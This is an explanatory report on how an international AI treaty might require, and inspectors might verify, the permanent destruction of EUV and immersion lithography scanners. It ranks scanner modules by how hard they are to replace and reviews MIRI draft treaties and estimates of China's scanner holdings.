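# Verified destruction of lithography scanners under an AI treaty

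## What a lithography scanner is and why a treaty might require its destruction

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer while both move. Chip factories need scanners to make advanced processors, and very few companies can build them. That scarcity interests researchers who want an international treaty to limit artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems on specialized chips, and a state without scanners cannot make more of those chips. Such a treaty might require some states to retire scanners permanently under foreign inspection. No treaty has yet done so, so anyone designing the procedure has to reason from the engineering of the machines and from how states have destroyed missiles, tanks, chemical plants and nuclear equipment.

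### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. For each layer, a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive film over the wafer. The scanner then shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, typically at four times its final size. Optics shrink the image onto the film. The light covers only a narrow strip of the mask at a time, so the mask and wafer move in step to expose the whole pattern. Each sweep prints a field of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, and the scanner repeats the sweep until fields cover the wafer. Chemicals then develop the film, leaving openings through which other machines etch the silicon or deposit material. The wafer returns to a scanner for layer after layer, and each layer must line up with the one below it to within a few nanometers, so the scanner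 has to measure positions precisely as well as project the pattern.

Two kinds of scanner matter for AI chips. An immersion DUV scanner uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, and its mask is also a mirror. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV scanners. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon supply nearly all immersion scanners.

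The wavelength matters because of a simple relation. The half-pitch, which is half the distance from one printed line to the next, equals

k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35 therefore bottoms out near 36 nanometers. An EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 reaches about 10 nanometers, and the newest EUV model, with an NA of 0.55, about 6. Working fabs stay somewhat above these floors.

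A fab can get below 36 nanometers with immersion scanners by splitting one layer over several exposures, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made its first "7-nanometer" generation this way. A treaty that removed every EUV scanner but left immersion scanners in place would therefore slow advanced chip production but not end it.

Both kinds consist of modules, large units that technicians can remove and replace as a whole. The source produces the light. In an EUV scanner, a powerful laser turns droplets of molten tin into glowing plasma, which emits the light, while an immersion scanner uses light directly from an argon fluoride laser. The illumination module shapes the light and spreads it evenly over the slit. The mask stage holds the mask and sweeps it back and forth at high acceleration. The projection optics, a set of mirrors or lenses, project a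 reduced image of the mask onto the wafer. The wafer stages are two moving tables that let the machine measure one wafer while it exposes another. The metrology frame is shielded from vibration and holds the reference points for every position measurement. The control software synchronizes the modules and continually corrects for heat, drift and misalignment.

Some scanner modules are much harder to replace than others. If a crew destroys only the easily replaced ones, the damage may look extensive but delay the owner by only a few months.

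### Why an AI treaty might reach scanners

Plans for an AI treaty usually start with the chips, because inspectors can count them and few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, argues that fabs capable of producing frontier AI chips are today too large and complex to build in secret, so a regime can track each new chip from the fab onward. It treats tracking chipmaking tools as a supplement that would strengthen control over fabs if the regime has to catch ever smaller amounts of computing power.

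A more drastic plan is a "chip production moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips, which Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. They consider a moratorium practical because chip production is expensive, bulky and fragile, and because rival states could check it independently, since they need only establish that nobody is making new cutting-edge chips. They rate the verified shutdown of fabs, checked by satellite imagery and electricity monitoring, as high in technological readiness, but control of equipment and materials as only medium. The shutdown they describe is deactivation, so the scanners inside a fab might still work even after a satellite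 shows that the fab has stopped running.

The idea of controlling AI through scanners has also reached the general press in the Netherlands, where ASML builds them. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, reports a proposal by Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten that ASML should sell its most advanced scanners only to organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely. He shares their worry but rejects the remedy because, he argues, only international agreements can meaningfully limit AI. Another weakness of a sales ban is that it does not affect the installed base, meaning the scanners that customers already have.

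The fullest attempt at treaty language also comes from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Their definition of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" lists lithography first, followed by deposition, etch, metrology, test and packaging tools. Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between member states have a presumption of approval, but sales of manufacturing equipment do not, and they need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Sales of either chips or equipment to non-members have a presumption of denial.

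Scher and colleagues justify the difference by how long chips and manufacturing capacity last. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, so a bad sale does limited harm, whereas manufacturing capacity can produce chips for many years. They particularly fear that a country could join, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection and then withdraw. For the same reason, a clause lets the Council cap annual production of AI chips, to keep any member from building up capacity for a breakout, meaning a rush to superintelligence before others can intervene.

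*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same rules on equipment. It puts an International Superintelligence Agency in charge of them and omits the production cap. Its notes on production repeat the argument from lifetimes almost word for word. People from MIRI also wrote the book, so the agreement between the two drafts isn't independent confirmation.

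Both drafts let chip production continue under monitoring, because the chips have valuable uses that pose no danger. Decommissioning fabs is a fallback. The drafters write that if monitoring production and stopping smuggling proved infeasible, states could ban all new AI chips. Inspectors would then have to confirm that each fab makes only other kinds of chips or has shut down permanently. Under Article VI, oversight of a decommissioned fab ends once the supervising body is satisfied with how the work was done, but the drafters do not say what would satisfy it.

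### Inspection without a destruction procedure

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits as ways to check that a working fab has the capacity its owner declares and does not make or ship chips without authorization. They rate this package as highly feasible and ready in under a year. They give supply chain tracking, which includes EUV machines, a medium rating and a timeline of one to three years. They stress that these are quick, low-confidence estimates, and that all of them assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The later MIRI paper on halting AI gives fab inspection only a medium rating.

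An inventory audit also needs a rule for taking machines off the list. Suppose a state declares forty scanners and an inspector later finds thirty-eight. The owner says the other two broke down and were scrapped. Unless someone witnessed the scrapping, the inspector cannot tell whether the machines were scrapped or stolen.

The MIRI draft has rules for verifying the destruction of AI chips but no equivalent for scanners. Under Article V, a broken or surplus AI chip counts as a working chip until the coalition's technical body certifies its destruction. Owners may destroy chips only under supervision and by an approved method, a certificate must record the destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell components without express permission. The closest provision for scanners is Article XV, on withdrawal, which gives a departing state twelve months to hand over its "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI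 is artificial superintelligence) or make them "permanently inoperable". Article XV lists advanced chipmaking equipment as an example of such assets and refers to Article V for the method, but Article V deals with chips and leaves the details to an unwritten annex. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has the same cross-reference and the same gap.

Neither draft treaty contains a procedure for destroying a scanner, and neither do the inspection and shutdown measures in the two verification papers. The rule for chips would not be adequate for scanners. Chips are small enough to shred in seconds, but a scanner is a room-sized assembly of modules, many of them useful in other scanners. Its design also includes trade secrets that the owner and the manufacturer will not want a foreign inspector to see.

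Another difficulty is that the withdrawal clause requires a state to cooperate just when it has decided to leave. Scher and colleagues themselves point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. One option they mention is to place key infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it. The alternative is to retire machines early, while every party still supports the treaty.

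### Terms, and four questions for every precedent

The terms arms-control treaties use for retiring weapons fit scanners reasonably well. Elimination puts an item beyond restoration, so it no longer counts against a treaty limit. Conversion alters an item for a permitted use, so it stops counting even though it still exists. For instance, a scanner might be altered so that it can still print coarse patterns for car electronics but not fine ones. Cannibalization means taking parts from a retired machine to repair, improve or build another. This is the characteristic danger with scanners, because parts from one that no longer runs can keep several others running.

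Restoration time is how long a determined owner would need to return an eliminated or converted item to its former capability. Elimination is always a matter of degree, because a state that once had scanners might build or buy them again given enough money and years. The practical test is whether it could do so before other states noticed and reacted.

No precedent from missiles or chemical plants transfers to scanners unchanged, and four questions help to sort out what does:

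- What must the owner break? A treaty can demand the whole machine, or only the parts without which the rest is useless.
- Who sees it happen? Witnesses may be resident inspectors, visitors who arrive afterwards, cameras or satellites, and each leaves different room for deception.
- What may the owner keep? Permitted salvage lowers the cost of joining a treaty and feeds cannibalization.
- How long would restoration take? The answer depends on the other three, and also on what the owner can obtain from outside.

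### Destroying machines or leaving them idle

Leaving scanners idle is cheaper at first and may be enough for a short pause, but it gives other states less warning if the machines are brought back into use. If restoration takes time R and other states notice after a delay D that it has begun, they have R − D to respond. For an idle but intact scanner, R is probably no more than the weeks or months that engineers need to restart and recalibrate it. Adequate warning then depends on keeping D close to zero at every site for as long as the treaty lasts. Inspectors must guard against both the removal of machines and the unnoticed loss of modules. Destroying a scanner makes R large, so a lapse in monitoring does less damage, and the inspectors' work on that machine ends when they certify its destruction.

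Scher and colleagues write that if states decommissioned existing AI chips together with the chip supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. They offer no calculation, and the figure covers the loss of an entire industry. Losing only some scanners would cause a shorter delay. However thoroughly a state destroys a scanner, it can restore the lost capacity within the delivery time if it can order a replacement from ASML. Destroying scanners is therefore worthwhile only if new equipment and spare modules are also controlled.

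The main objection to destroying scanners is that it wastes useful machines. A scanner that prints AI chips can also print processors for phones, cars and hospital equipment, and an EUV scanner sells for well over $100 million. Scher and colleagues consider destroying chips and shutting down production to lengthen breakout times, but reject both. They think that states can track chips and verify their use, and that the extra time does not clearly justify either measure.

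The second part of the objection is that if the treaty collapses, a state that honestly destroyed its scanners would be behind one that hid some or had fewer to lose. A government that foresees this may refuse to sign. Destruction also creates a problem if the treaty succeeds, because the restrictions are meant to end once developers can build advanced AI safely. Barnett and colleagues list reversibility among the things a halt's design must take into account.

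The second part of the objection is weaker if the scanner makers stay in business under supervision. The world could then replace the lost machines over some years by common consent, but no single owner could do so quickly and alone. If the makers also shut down, their skilled staff and suppliers would scatter, and the objection would apply in full.

How much destruction would waste depends mostly on how many scanners a treaty condemns. Destroying every advanced scanner would be very hard to defend while monitored production remains possible. A cap on production, however, leaves a definite surplus of scanners with no permitted use. The case for destruction is strongest for this surplus, because keeping it intact preserves the capacity for rapid breakout that the cap is meant to prevent.

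## Which parts of an EUV scanner are hardest to replace

A scanner cannot print without all of its modules, so an owner can run only as many scanners as it has complete sets. Suppose a state has N EUV scanners of the same model. Inspectors destroy d copies of one module, and the state has or can obtain s spare copies. That module then limits the state to

N − d + s

working scanners, and the module with the lowest total limits the whole fleet. Destroying a module therefore does nothing to the limit unless d is larger than s. Even a module that is extremely hard to make is a poor target if warehouses hold plenty of spares.

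### The drive laser and the tin droplets

The light path begins in the drive laser, one floor below the scanner's cleanroom, where a small laser emits infrared pulses and a chain of amplifiers strengthens them (Fomenkov, *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, ASML talk, 2019). The German company TRUMPF builds the drive laser and says the pulses are amplified more than 10,000 times, from a few watts to 40 kilowatts. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* names TRUMPF as the sole supplier and calls the laser the most powerful ever to go into series production, with a one-megawatt power supply.

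According to *EUV complexity*, a note on the trade site optics.org, the laser weighs around 17 tonnes and has more than 457,000 parts. TRUMPF (2025) has announced a successor that weighs over 20 tonnes, with series production due to start in 2026. An inspection crew that tracked only the machine in the cleanroom would miss the laser.

Mirrors carry the laser pulses up to the source vessel, a vacuum chamber where they hit the tin. A droplet generator melts the tin and pushes it through a fine nozzle. Vibration breaks the jet into small drops, which merge into larger, evenly spaced ones. In the machines Fomenkov describes, the drops were 27 micrometers wide and flew at 80 meters per second, and the laser hit 50,000 of them a second. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* gives the current rate as 60,000. A weak first pulse spreads each drop into a wider target. The main pulse then turns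 it into a plasma at around 220,000 °C, which emits EUV light.

The laser pulses are hard to time. A drop of tin moves 80 micrometers in a microsecond, and the first pulse is only about 100 micrometers across, so a pulse that fires one microsecond late misses. Most of the power is also lost. Fomenkov reports that 21.5 kilowatts of laser power on the tin produced about 1.3 kilowatts of usable EUV light (6 percent), of which 250 watts left the source. Commercial sources now exceed 400 watts, according to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026).

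ASML makes the source itself, since it bought its supplier, the American company Cymer, in 2012. The droplet generator wears out quickly. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports that its life rose from about 100 hours in 2014 to over 1,000 in 2019, while Fomenkov gives an average of more than 700 hours in customers' fabs. At either figure, the unit must be replaced or overhauled every month or so, so fabs need a steady supply. Lead times for the laser, the vessel and the droplet generator are not public.

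### The collector mirror

The plasma shines in all directions. A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector, 650 millimeters across, catches part of the light and focuses it through a small opening into the rest of the scanner. The German optics company ZEISS is the collector's only supplier. Light strikes the center and the rim at different angles, so ZEISS has to vary the thickness of the reflective layers for the whole surface to reflect the same wavelength.

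The plasma also sends tin vapor, fast tin ions and small particles toward the collector mirror. Hydrogen gas slows the ions, and hydrogen atoms turn deposited tin into a gas that pumps can remove, but the mirror still dulls. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* summarizes an ASML talk in which the collector lost 10 percent of its reflectivity after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second.

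ASML has responded by making the collector easier to change. According to Fomenkov, the swap took 120 hours, 50 hours, 28 hours and finally under 8 hours on four successive models. Part of the gain came from adding doors to the vessel, according to a visitor's report from EUV Litho. Technicians previously had to take a large part of the scanner apart to reach the collector. ASML (2023) has also presented a more reflective "Next Generation Collector Module", which suggests that it treats the collector as a part to upgrade as well as replace.

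Destroying only the collector therefore proves little, even though few companies could make one. If a state has ten scanners, each with a collector installed, and six spares, it still has twelve collectors after inspectors destroy four. Technicians can install a replacement in about a shift. How long ZEISS needs to make a collector is not public, but production time matters less than the number of spares, and operators have to keep spares because collectors wear out so quickly.

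Because collectors wear out, a treaty body could also police working scanners by controlling deliveries of new collectors. A scanner running in secret would gradually lose light, and its owner would have to find replacements. Controlling deliveries would not affect a scanner in storage, so it could not substitute for destroying retired machines.

### How much light reaches the wafer

From the collector, the light enters the illuminator, which is also made by ZEISS, has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tonnes. *Optics for EUV Lithography*, a ZEISS talk (Migura, 2019), shows that two of the illuminator's mirrors are arrays of small facets. Tilting the facets changes the directions from which the light reaches the mask without wasting light.

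The next mirror in the light's path is the mask. Each mask is made for a particular chip design, and fabs change masks from job to job, so destroying masks would not put a scanner out of use. After the mask, the projection optics shrink the image and project it onto the wafer.

*Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) counts four illuminator mirrors and six projection mirrors in current machines, each of which absorbs more than 30 percent of the light. With the collector, that makes eleven reflections. If every mirror returns 70 percent, the share that survives is

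0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent. Counting the mask as a twelfth mirror gives 1.4 percent, which matches the figure in *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025) for a proposed design with twelve reflections. Real losses are larger. Fomenkov lists the collector's reflectivity as 41 percent, and the dark parts of the mask absorb light on purpose. Of 250 watts leaving the source, the mask and the ten mirrors after the collector would leave at most 5 watts for the wafer.

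Anyone copying the mirrors has to get every one nearly right, because the light lost at each reflection compounds. If the coatings reflected 60 percent of the light instead of 70, only 0.36 percent would remain after eleven reflections, less than a fifth as much, and each wafer would take several times longer to expose. Dulling one mirror's coating would not be enough to destroy a scanner, because evenly losing half of that mirror's reflectivity would halve the light but leave the scanner able to print slowly.

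### The projection optics

The shape of a projection mirror is even more demanding than its coating. Migura gives three tolerances, all as root-mean-square deviations, a kind of average error. The overall shape must be within 50 picometers (thousandths of a nanometer), or the image distorts. Medium-scale ripples must stay below 80 picometers, or stray light reduces contrast, and the finest roughness must stay below 100, or the mirror loses light. All three tolerances are smaller than an atom, which is a few hundred picometers across. According to ZEISS, if such a mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be about a tenth of a millimeter high.

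The mirror coating has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each layer is a few nanometers thick, and ZEISS has to control its thickness to within 0.2 percent, which is less than 10 picometers. In the scanner, actuators hold the tilt of each mirror to less than a billionth of a radian.

To reach these figures, ZEISS repeatedly polishes a mirror under computer control, measures it with an interferometer and corrects it with an ion beam. *High-NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Graeupner, 2021) shows an error of 0.5 nanometers after the first polishing loop, ten times the tolerance that Migura gives for overall shape. For the newest optics, the stages after the mirrors are made include gluing them to mounts, testing each module's vibration, fitting the modules into frames and aligning them (Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues, 2021). The finished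 projection optics of a standard EUV scanner have around 20,000 parts and weigh 2 tonnes. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, each optical component must sit within a nanometer of its correct position.

Few lead times are published. *ASML*, a newsletter article on the supply chain by Frontier | Winston (2026), says without citing a source that a standard EUV mirror takes months to make. A full set has six mirrors, which ZEISS can presumably make in parallel. The set must then be assembled and aligned, and there is no public figure for how long that takes. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that component lead times have grown as the company's products became more complex, but gives no numbers.

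ASML says that ZEISS's output limits how many lithography systems it can build, and that it would effectively be out of business if ZEISS stopped making optics for a long period. ASML delivered 48 EUV systems in 2025, slightly less than one a week, so making a replacement set of optics would probably mean one fewer new scanner. Any new customer would also have to wait behind existing orders. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts ASML's order backlog at €38.8 billion at the end of 2025. If nearly all of that is for machines, it equals about a year and a half of machine sales at the 2025 rate.

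A state that could not buy from ZEISS would wait much longer. ZEISS held its first EUV workshop in 1995 and delivered the first series-produced optics in 2012. The state could go faster than ZEISS did, because it would know that the method works and could read the published research. But it would still have to build the measuring instruments before it could make the mirrors, because polishing can only correct errors that the instruments can measure.

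Fabs routinely replace collectors, but nothing in ASML's service figures suggests that they do the same with projection optics. The number of complete spare sets of these optics held by ASML, ZEISS or customers is not public. Inspectors would need this number, since it is the s in the formula at the start.

### Stages and software

The wafer stages must move fast with nanometer accuracy. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* describes a machine that corrects its optics and stages separately for each wafer. The current NXE:3800E processes 220 wafers an hour with an overlay error, the misalignment between one layer and the layer below, of at most 0.9 nanometers. ASML builds and integrates the stages, but ZEISS makes their mirror blocks, the rigid structures on which the exact alignment of mask and wafer depends.

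No lead time or spares figure is public for the stages, but they are the modules most likely to be useful in another model. Tom's Hardware reports that the NXE:3800E shares its bottom module, including the wafer handler and faster stage mechanics, with ASML's High-NA machines. ASML confirms that it designed the two platforms to share as much as possible, partly to allow future reuse. This saves fabs money, but stages from a retired standard scanner might also keep a more advanced one running.

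Software is essential too. ASML writes that its systems could not make ever-smaller features without its system and process control software. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, makes the stronger claim that the hardware is practically inert without the software and the suppliers' help. But destroying software makes no sense because it can be copied perfectly. If a crew wipes the disks of a retired scanner, the same programs still run on every other scanner of that model.

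### What changes in High-NA machines

ASML's newest EUV scanners, the High-NA models with a numerical aperture of 0.55, print features of about 8 nanometers, compared with 13 for standard models. ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using these scanners in volume production for some of its processors.

Light reaches the mask at a slight angle and reflects at the same angle the other way. A larger aperture widens the incoming and outgoing cones of light, so they begin to overlap. Tilting them farther apart makes the raised pattern on the mask cast shadows that ruin the contrast. The solution, Migura explains, is to shrink the image eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. This narrows the cones in the direction in which they would overlap, but halves the area that each sweep exposes. To maintain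 output with twice as many sweeps, the mask stage has to accelerate about four times as hard as before, and the wafer stage about twice as hard.

ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV lithography* lists more than 40,000 parts and a weight of about 12 tonnes for the projection optics, and more than 25,000 parts and over 6 tonnes for the illuminator. Single mirrors weigh several hundred kilograms. ZEISS says that machining one takes months, and Frontier | Winston puts the production time at around a year. ZEISS and ASML had to develop new equipment to measure the mirrors, including a vacuum chamber that measures five by ten meters and weighs more than 150 tonnes. Even with a perfect High-NA mirror to study, anyone trying to copy it would need similar equipment to check whether the copy matched.

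New optics take years to produce, even for an experienced manufacturer. Migura reported in 2019 that the design for this generation was final and mirror production had begun, and ZEISS delivered the first complete system in 2023. Those four years include building the factory and the instruments, so a repeat order would be much quicker.

High-NA scanners should therefore be easier to retire permanently. Few exist (ASML recognized revenue for four in 2025), so spare optics are probably scarce, and an 18-tonne optical system is hard to hide. According to Intel figures cited by Tom's Hardware, a High-NA scanner arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. Even an owner who had every module would need about that long to reassemble a dismantled one.

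### Ranking the modules

The table compares seven modules on five criteria. Spares and lead time carry the most weight in the ranking because they largely determine how long it would take to restore a scanner. The entries on damage and copying are inferred from how the modules work, not taken from published trials.

| Rank | Module | Makers | Lead time | Spares outside the machine | Is damage visible and beyond repair? | What an intact piece would teach a copier |
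|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Projection optics | ZEISS | Months per standard mirror, about a year for High-NA; full set not public | Probably few; number not public | Yes if the mirrors are in pieces; ZEISS might restore a lightly damaged surface | Mirror shapes and layout, but little about how to polish and measure them |
| 2 | Illuminator | ZEISS | Not public | Probably few; number not public | Yes if broken, but a crew must check many small facets | Facet layout and actuators |
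| 3 | Wafer and mask stages | ASML, with parts from ZEISS and others | Not public | Not public; some parts fit several models | Visible if crushed, but motors and sensors may survive | A great deal about motion control |
| 4 | Drive laser | TRUMPF | Not public | Not public; older units may become surplus as the new model arrives | Visible, but an owner might salvage single amplifiers | Amplifier layout; the underlying CO₂ laser is familiar technology |
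| 5 | Source vessel | ASML | Not public | Not public | Visible, but many parts are replaceable | A great deal about gas flow, tin debris and laser aiming |
| 6 | Collector | ZEISS | Not public | Many, because it wears out | Yes if broken | Shape and graded coating |
| 7 | Droplet generator | ASML | Not public | Many, because it wears out | Visible, but hardly matters | Nozzle design and droplet control |

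Each module has a single main supplier, so the number of makers does little to show which modules are hardest to replace. Counting only main suppliers may also miss other companies that could make some of the parts. ASML describes its usual policy as "single sourcing, dual competence", which implies that a second company knows how to make some components. Controls on spare parts would have to cover those companies as well. For EUV, however, ASML says that using several suppliers is often uneconomic.

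Ranks 1, 6 and 7 are fairly certain, but the order of ranks 2 to 5 could easily change if ASML and TRUMPF disclosed their lead times and inventories.

Which parts matter most depends on whether the aim is to prevent a scanner from being restored or from being copied. The projection optics matter most for restoration, because the owner can hardly replace them. Someone copying a scanner would probably learn more from the source vessel or a stage, which engineers can take apart and measure with ordinary tools. Having parts is not enough to build a working scanner, however. Jacobs describes a reported Chinese prototype, built from salvaged and mismatched parts, that had not produced any chips.

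### Whether destroying one module is enough

In principle, inspectors need to destroy only the projection optics. If a state has no spare sets and ZEISS will not deliver more, each set destroyed removes one scanner from the fleet. But inspectors must destroy the same module in every retired machine, because if one scanner loses its optics and another its source, the owner can combine the remaining parts into a complete scanner.

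Destroying the optics alone is enough only if the owner has no spare set. The projection optics and illuminator of a standard EUV scanner together weigh 3.5 tonnes and stand about 1.5 meters high, so a truck could carry them away. An inspector could not tell a usable mirror from a reject by eye, because the difference may be a fraction of a nanometer. An owner could therefore fit rejected mirrors before the inspectors arrived, let the crew destroy those, and keep the good ones. If the rest of the machine were left intact, one successful swap would preserve a working scanner. If the stages and source also had to be destroyed, the owner would have to hide those too and find or keep a 17-tonne laser.

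Parts that the crew leaves intact can also serve as spares for the scanners a state keeps. Chen reports that EUV scanners were available between 75 and 95 percent of the time in mid-2021. Suppose a state retires five scanners and keeps five running at 75 percent availability, which gives the output of 3.75 scanners running continuously. If sources and stages from the retired scanners raised availability to 95 percent, output would rise to 4.75, a gain equivalent to one scanner running continuously. This is close to the most that spares could add, because some downtime isn't caused by missing parts and availability has probably improved since 2021.

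Destroying more than the optics would waste stages and sources that could serve in scanners the treaty permits. The strength of this objection depends on whether the state keeps any EUV scanners. A state that keeps none has no domestic use for the leftover parts and could return them to ASML under supervision, if the treaty body counts them on arrival. A state that keeps some has both a motive to reuse the parts and the technicians to do it, so the projection optics, illuminator, stages and source vessel of each scanner it gives up should be destroyed together, unless the treaty body takes custody of the stages and vessel. Collectors and droplet generators can stay in use under a delivery quota, since destroying a few would not change how many scanners the state can run.

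## Which parts of an immersion DUV scanner are hardest to replace

Immersion scanners use 193-nanometer light, which passes through air and glass, unlike EUV light. Their optics are therefore mostly lenses, and more companies know how to make the parts. There are also far more immersion scanners than EUV scanners. ASML delivered 48 EUV systems in 2025 and sold 131 immersion systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. Owners can also buy used machines, and China has begun to build its own.

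### The excimer laser

An immersion scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which sends an electric discharge through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon. The argon and fluorine briefly form molecules, which emit light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers as they break apart. Glass bends each wavelength by a slightly different amount, and the scanner's lens cannot correct the resulting blur because it is made almost entirely of one kind of glass. The laser therefore contains optics that narrow its light to a range of less than a thousandth of a nanometer.

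The laser stands in its own cabinet, and a tube carries the beam to the scanner. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply nearly all of these lasers. The electrical discharge in the laser's gas chamber erodes the electrodes, so technicians regularly replace the chamber, and fabs need a steady supply of new ones. An owner can disconnect a laser from one scanner and connect it to another. If inspectors destroyed only the lasers of retired scanners, the owner could buy replacements from either company or take working lasers from scanners that had broken down.

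### The projection lens

The water film lets the lens gather a wider cone of light. The numerical aperture equals

NA = n × sin θ

where n is the refractive index of the material above the wafer and θ is the steepest angle at which light arrives. In air, n is about 1, so NA cannot exceed 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength. An NA of 1.35 therefore requires sin θ ≈ 0.94, which means that some rays arrive about 70 degrees from the vertical. A design that used only lenses would need enormous pieces of glass to bend light so steeply, so the designers add a few curved mirrors, which also help to keep the image flat.

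Most of the lens elements are fused silica, a very pure glass. Over years of use, laser pulses make fused silica slightly denser, which distorts the image. Calcium fluoride withstands the light better, so designers use it where the light is most intense. Manufacturers have to grow it slowly as large single crystals. The crystal also bends light differently depending on the light's polarization, so lens makers have to orient the pieces so that their effects cancel.

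The lens is hard to make, but the tolerance for each surface is looser than for an EUV mirror. A bump of height h on a mirror changes the length of the light's path by 2h, because the light covers the distance twice. On fused silica, with an index of about 1.56, the same bump changes the path by only 0.56h. The permissible error also grows with the wavelength. For the same relative effect on the image, a lens surface can therefore be

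(2 / 0.56) × (193 / 13.5) ≈ 51

times less accurate than an EUV mirror. The real advantage is smaller, because an immersion lens has many more surfaces and their errors add up.

ZEISS makes the lenses for ASML's scanners, and Nikon makes its own. Nikon sells few immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's share of that market at an estimated 98.7 percent. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years in lithography, writes in *Lithography War* that Nikon's machines are as good as ASML's but still cannot get into advanced fabs. If this is right, a state that lost its ASML scanners could turn to Nikon, so controls on ZEISS's deliveries would have to cover Nikon's deliveries too. Nikon would more likely supply complete scanners than lenses, because a Nikon lens would not fit an ASML machine without extensive redesign.

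### The immersion hood, the stages and the encoders

The immersion hood surrounds the bottom of the lens. It feeds ultrapure water into a gap of about a tenth of a millimeter and sucks it out around the edge while the wafer moves quickly underneath. If the water breaks up, droplets stay on the wafer or bubbles enter the light's path, and both spoil chips. The hood took years to develop, but it is a small part that technicians can replace.

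Older ASML models track the two wafer stages with laser beams that cross the open space around them, where small changes in the air disturb the reading. In the newer NXT models, encoders on each stage read fine gratings on plates a short distance above.

This accuracy matters most for multipatterning, which splits one layer over several exposures. According to Tom's Hardware, the NXT:1980i, the most common model in China, has a matched-machine overlay of 2.5 nanometers, meaning that two different scanners can print successive patterns on the same wafer with at most that much misalignment. A scanner with poor encoders could still print, but its patterns would not line up well enough for advanced chips.

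### Ranking the modules

The table uses the same tests as for the EUV modules, except lead time, because the makers do not publish it for any of these modules. As with EUV, most entries are inferences from how the modules work.

| Rank | Module | Makers | Spares outside the machine | Is damage visible and beyond repair? | What an intact piece would teach a copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Projection lens | ZEISS for ASML; Nikon for itself | Probably few, apart from those in used scanners | Yes, if a crew breaks every element | Layout and choice of glass, but little about polishing or crystal growth |
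| 2 | Wafer stages, encoders and grating plates | ASML; Nikon | Not public; used scanners contain them | Yes for broken plates; motors may survive | A great deal about motion control |
| 3 | Illuminator | ZEISS for ASML; Nikon for itself | Not public; used scanners contain them | Yes, if broken | Layout of the optics |
| 4 | Excimer laser | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Many, because chambers wear out and lasers can change scanners | Visible, but many parts are replaceable | A great deal about the discharge and the narrowing optics |
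| 5 | Immersion hood | ASML; Nikon | Probably many | Visible, but hardly matters | Shape of the water and gas channels |

The lens ranks first because making one requires slow-growing crystals, precise polishing and long alignment, and because the owner can hardly get one except from ZEISS or another scanner. The stages rank above the illuminator, unlike in the EUV ranking, because a DUV illuminator uses glass and does not need a long series of nearly perfect mirrors. That order is a guess, and a published list of spares could reverse it.

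### How many immersion scanners China has

The most detailed public count comes from a September 26, 2026 report by Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a Washington think tank that favors banning sales of immersion scanners to China. They estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 ASML immersion scanners between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* divides the total into about 270 NXT:1980i scanners, 28 more advanced machines and about 45 older ones.

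The figure is a running total of imports. Brown and Khan do not subtract scanners that fabs have since retired or re-exported, and they leave out foreign-owned fabs in China. A treaty inventory would have to correct for both and add any Nikon machines.

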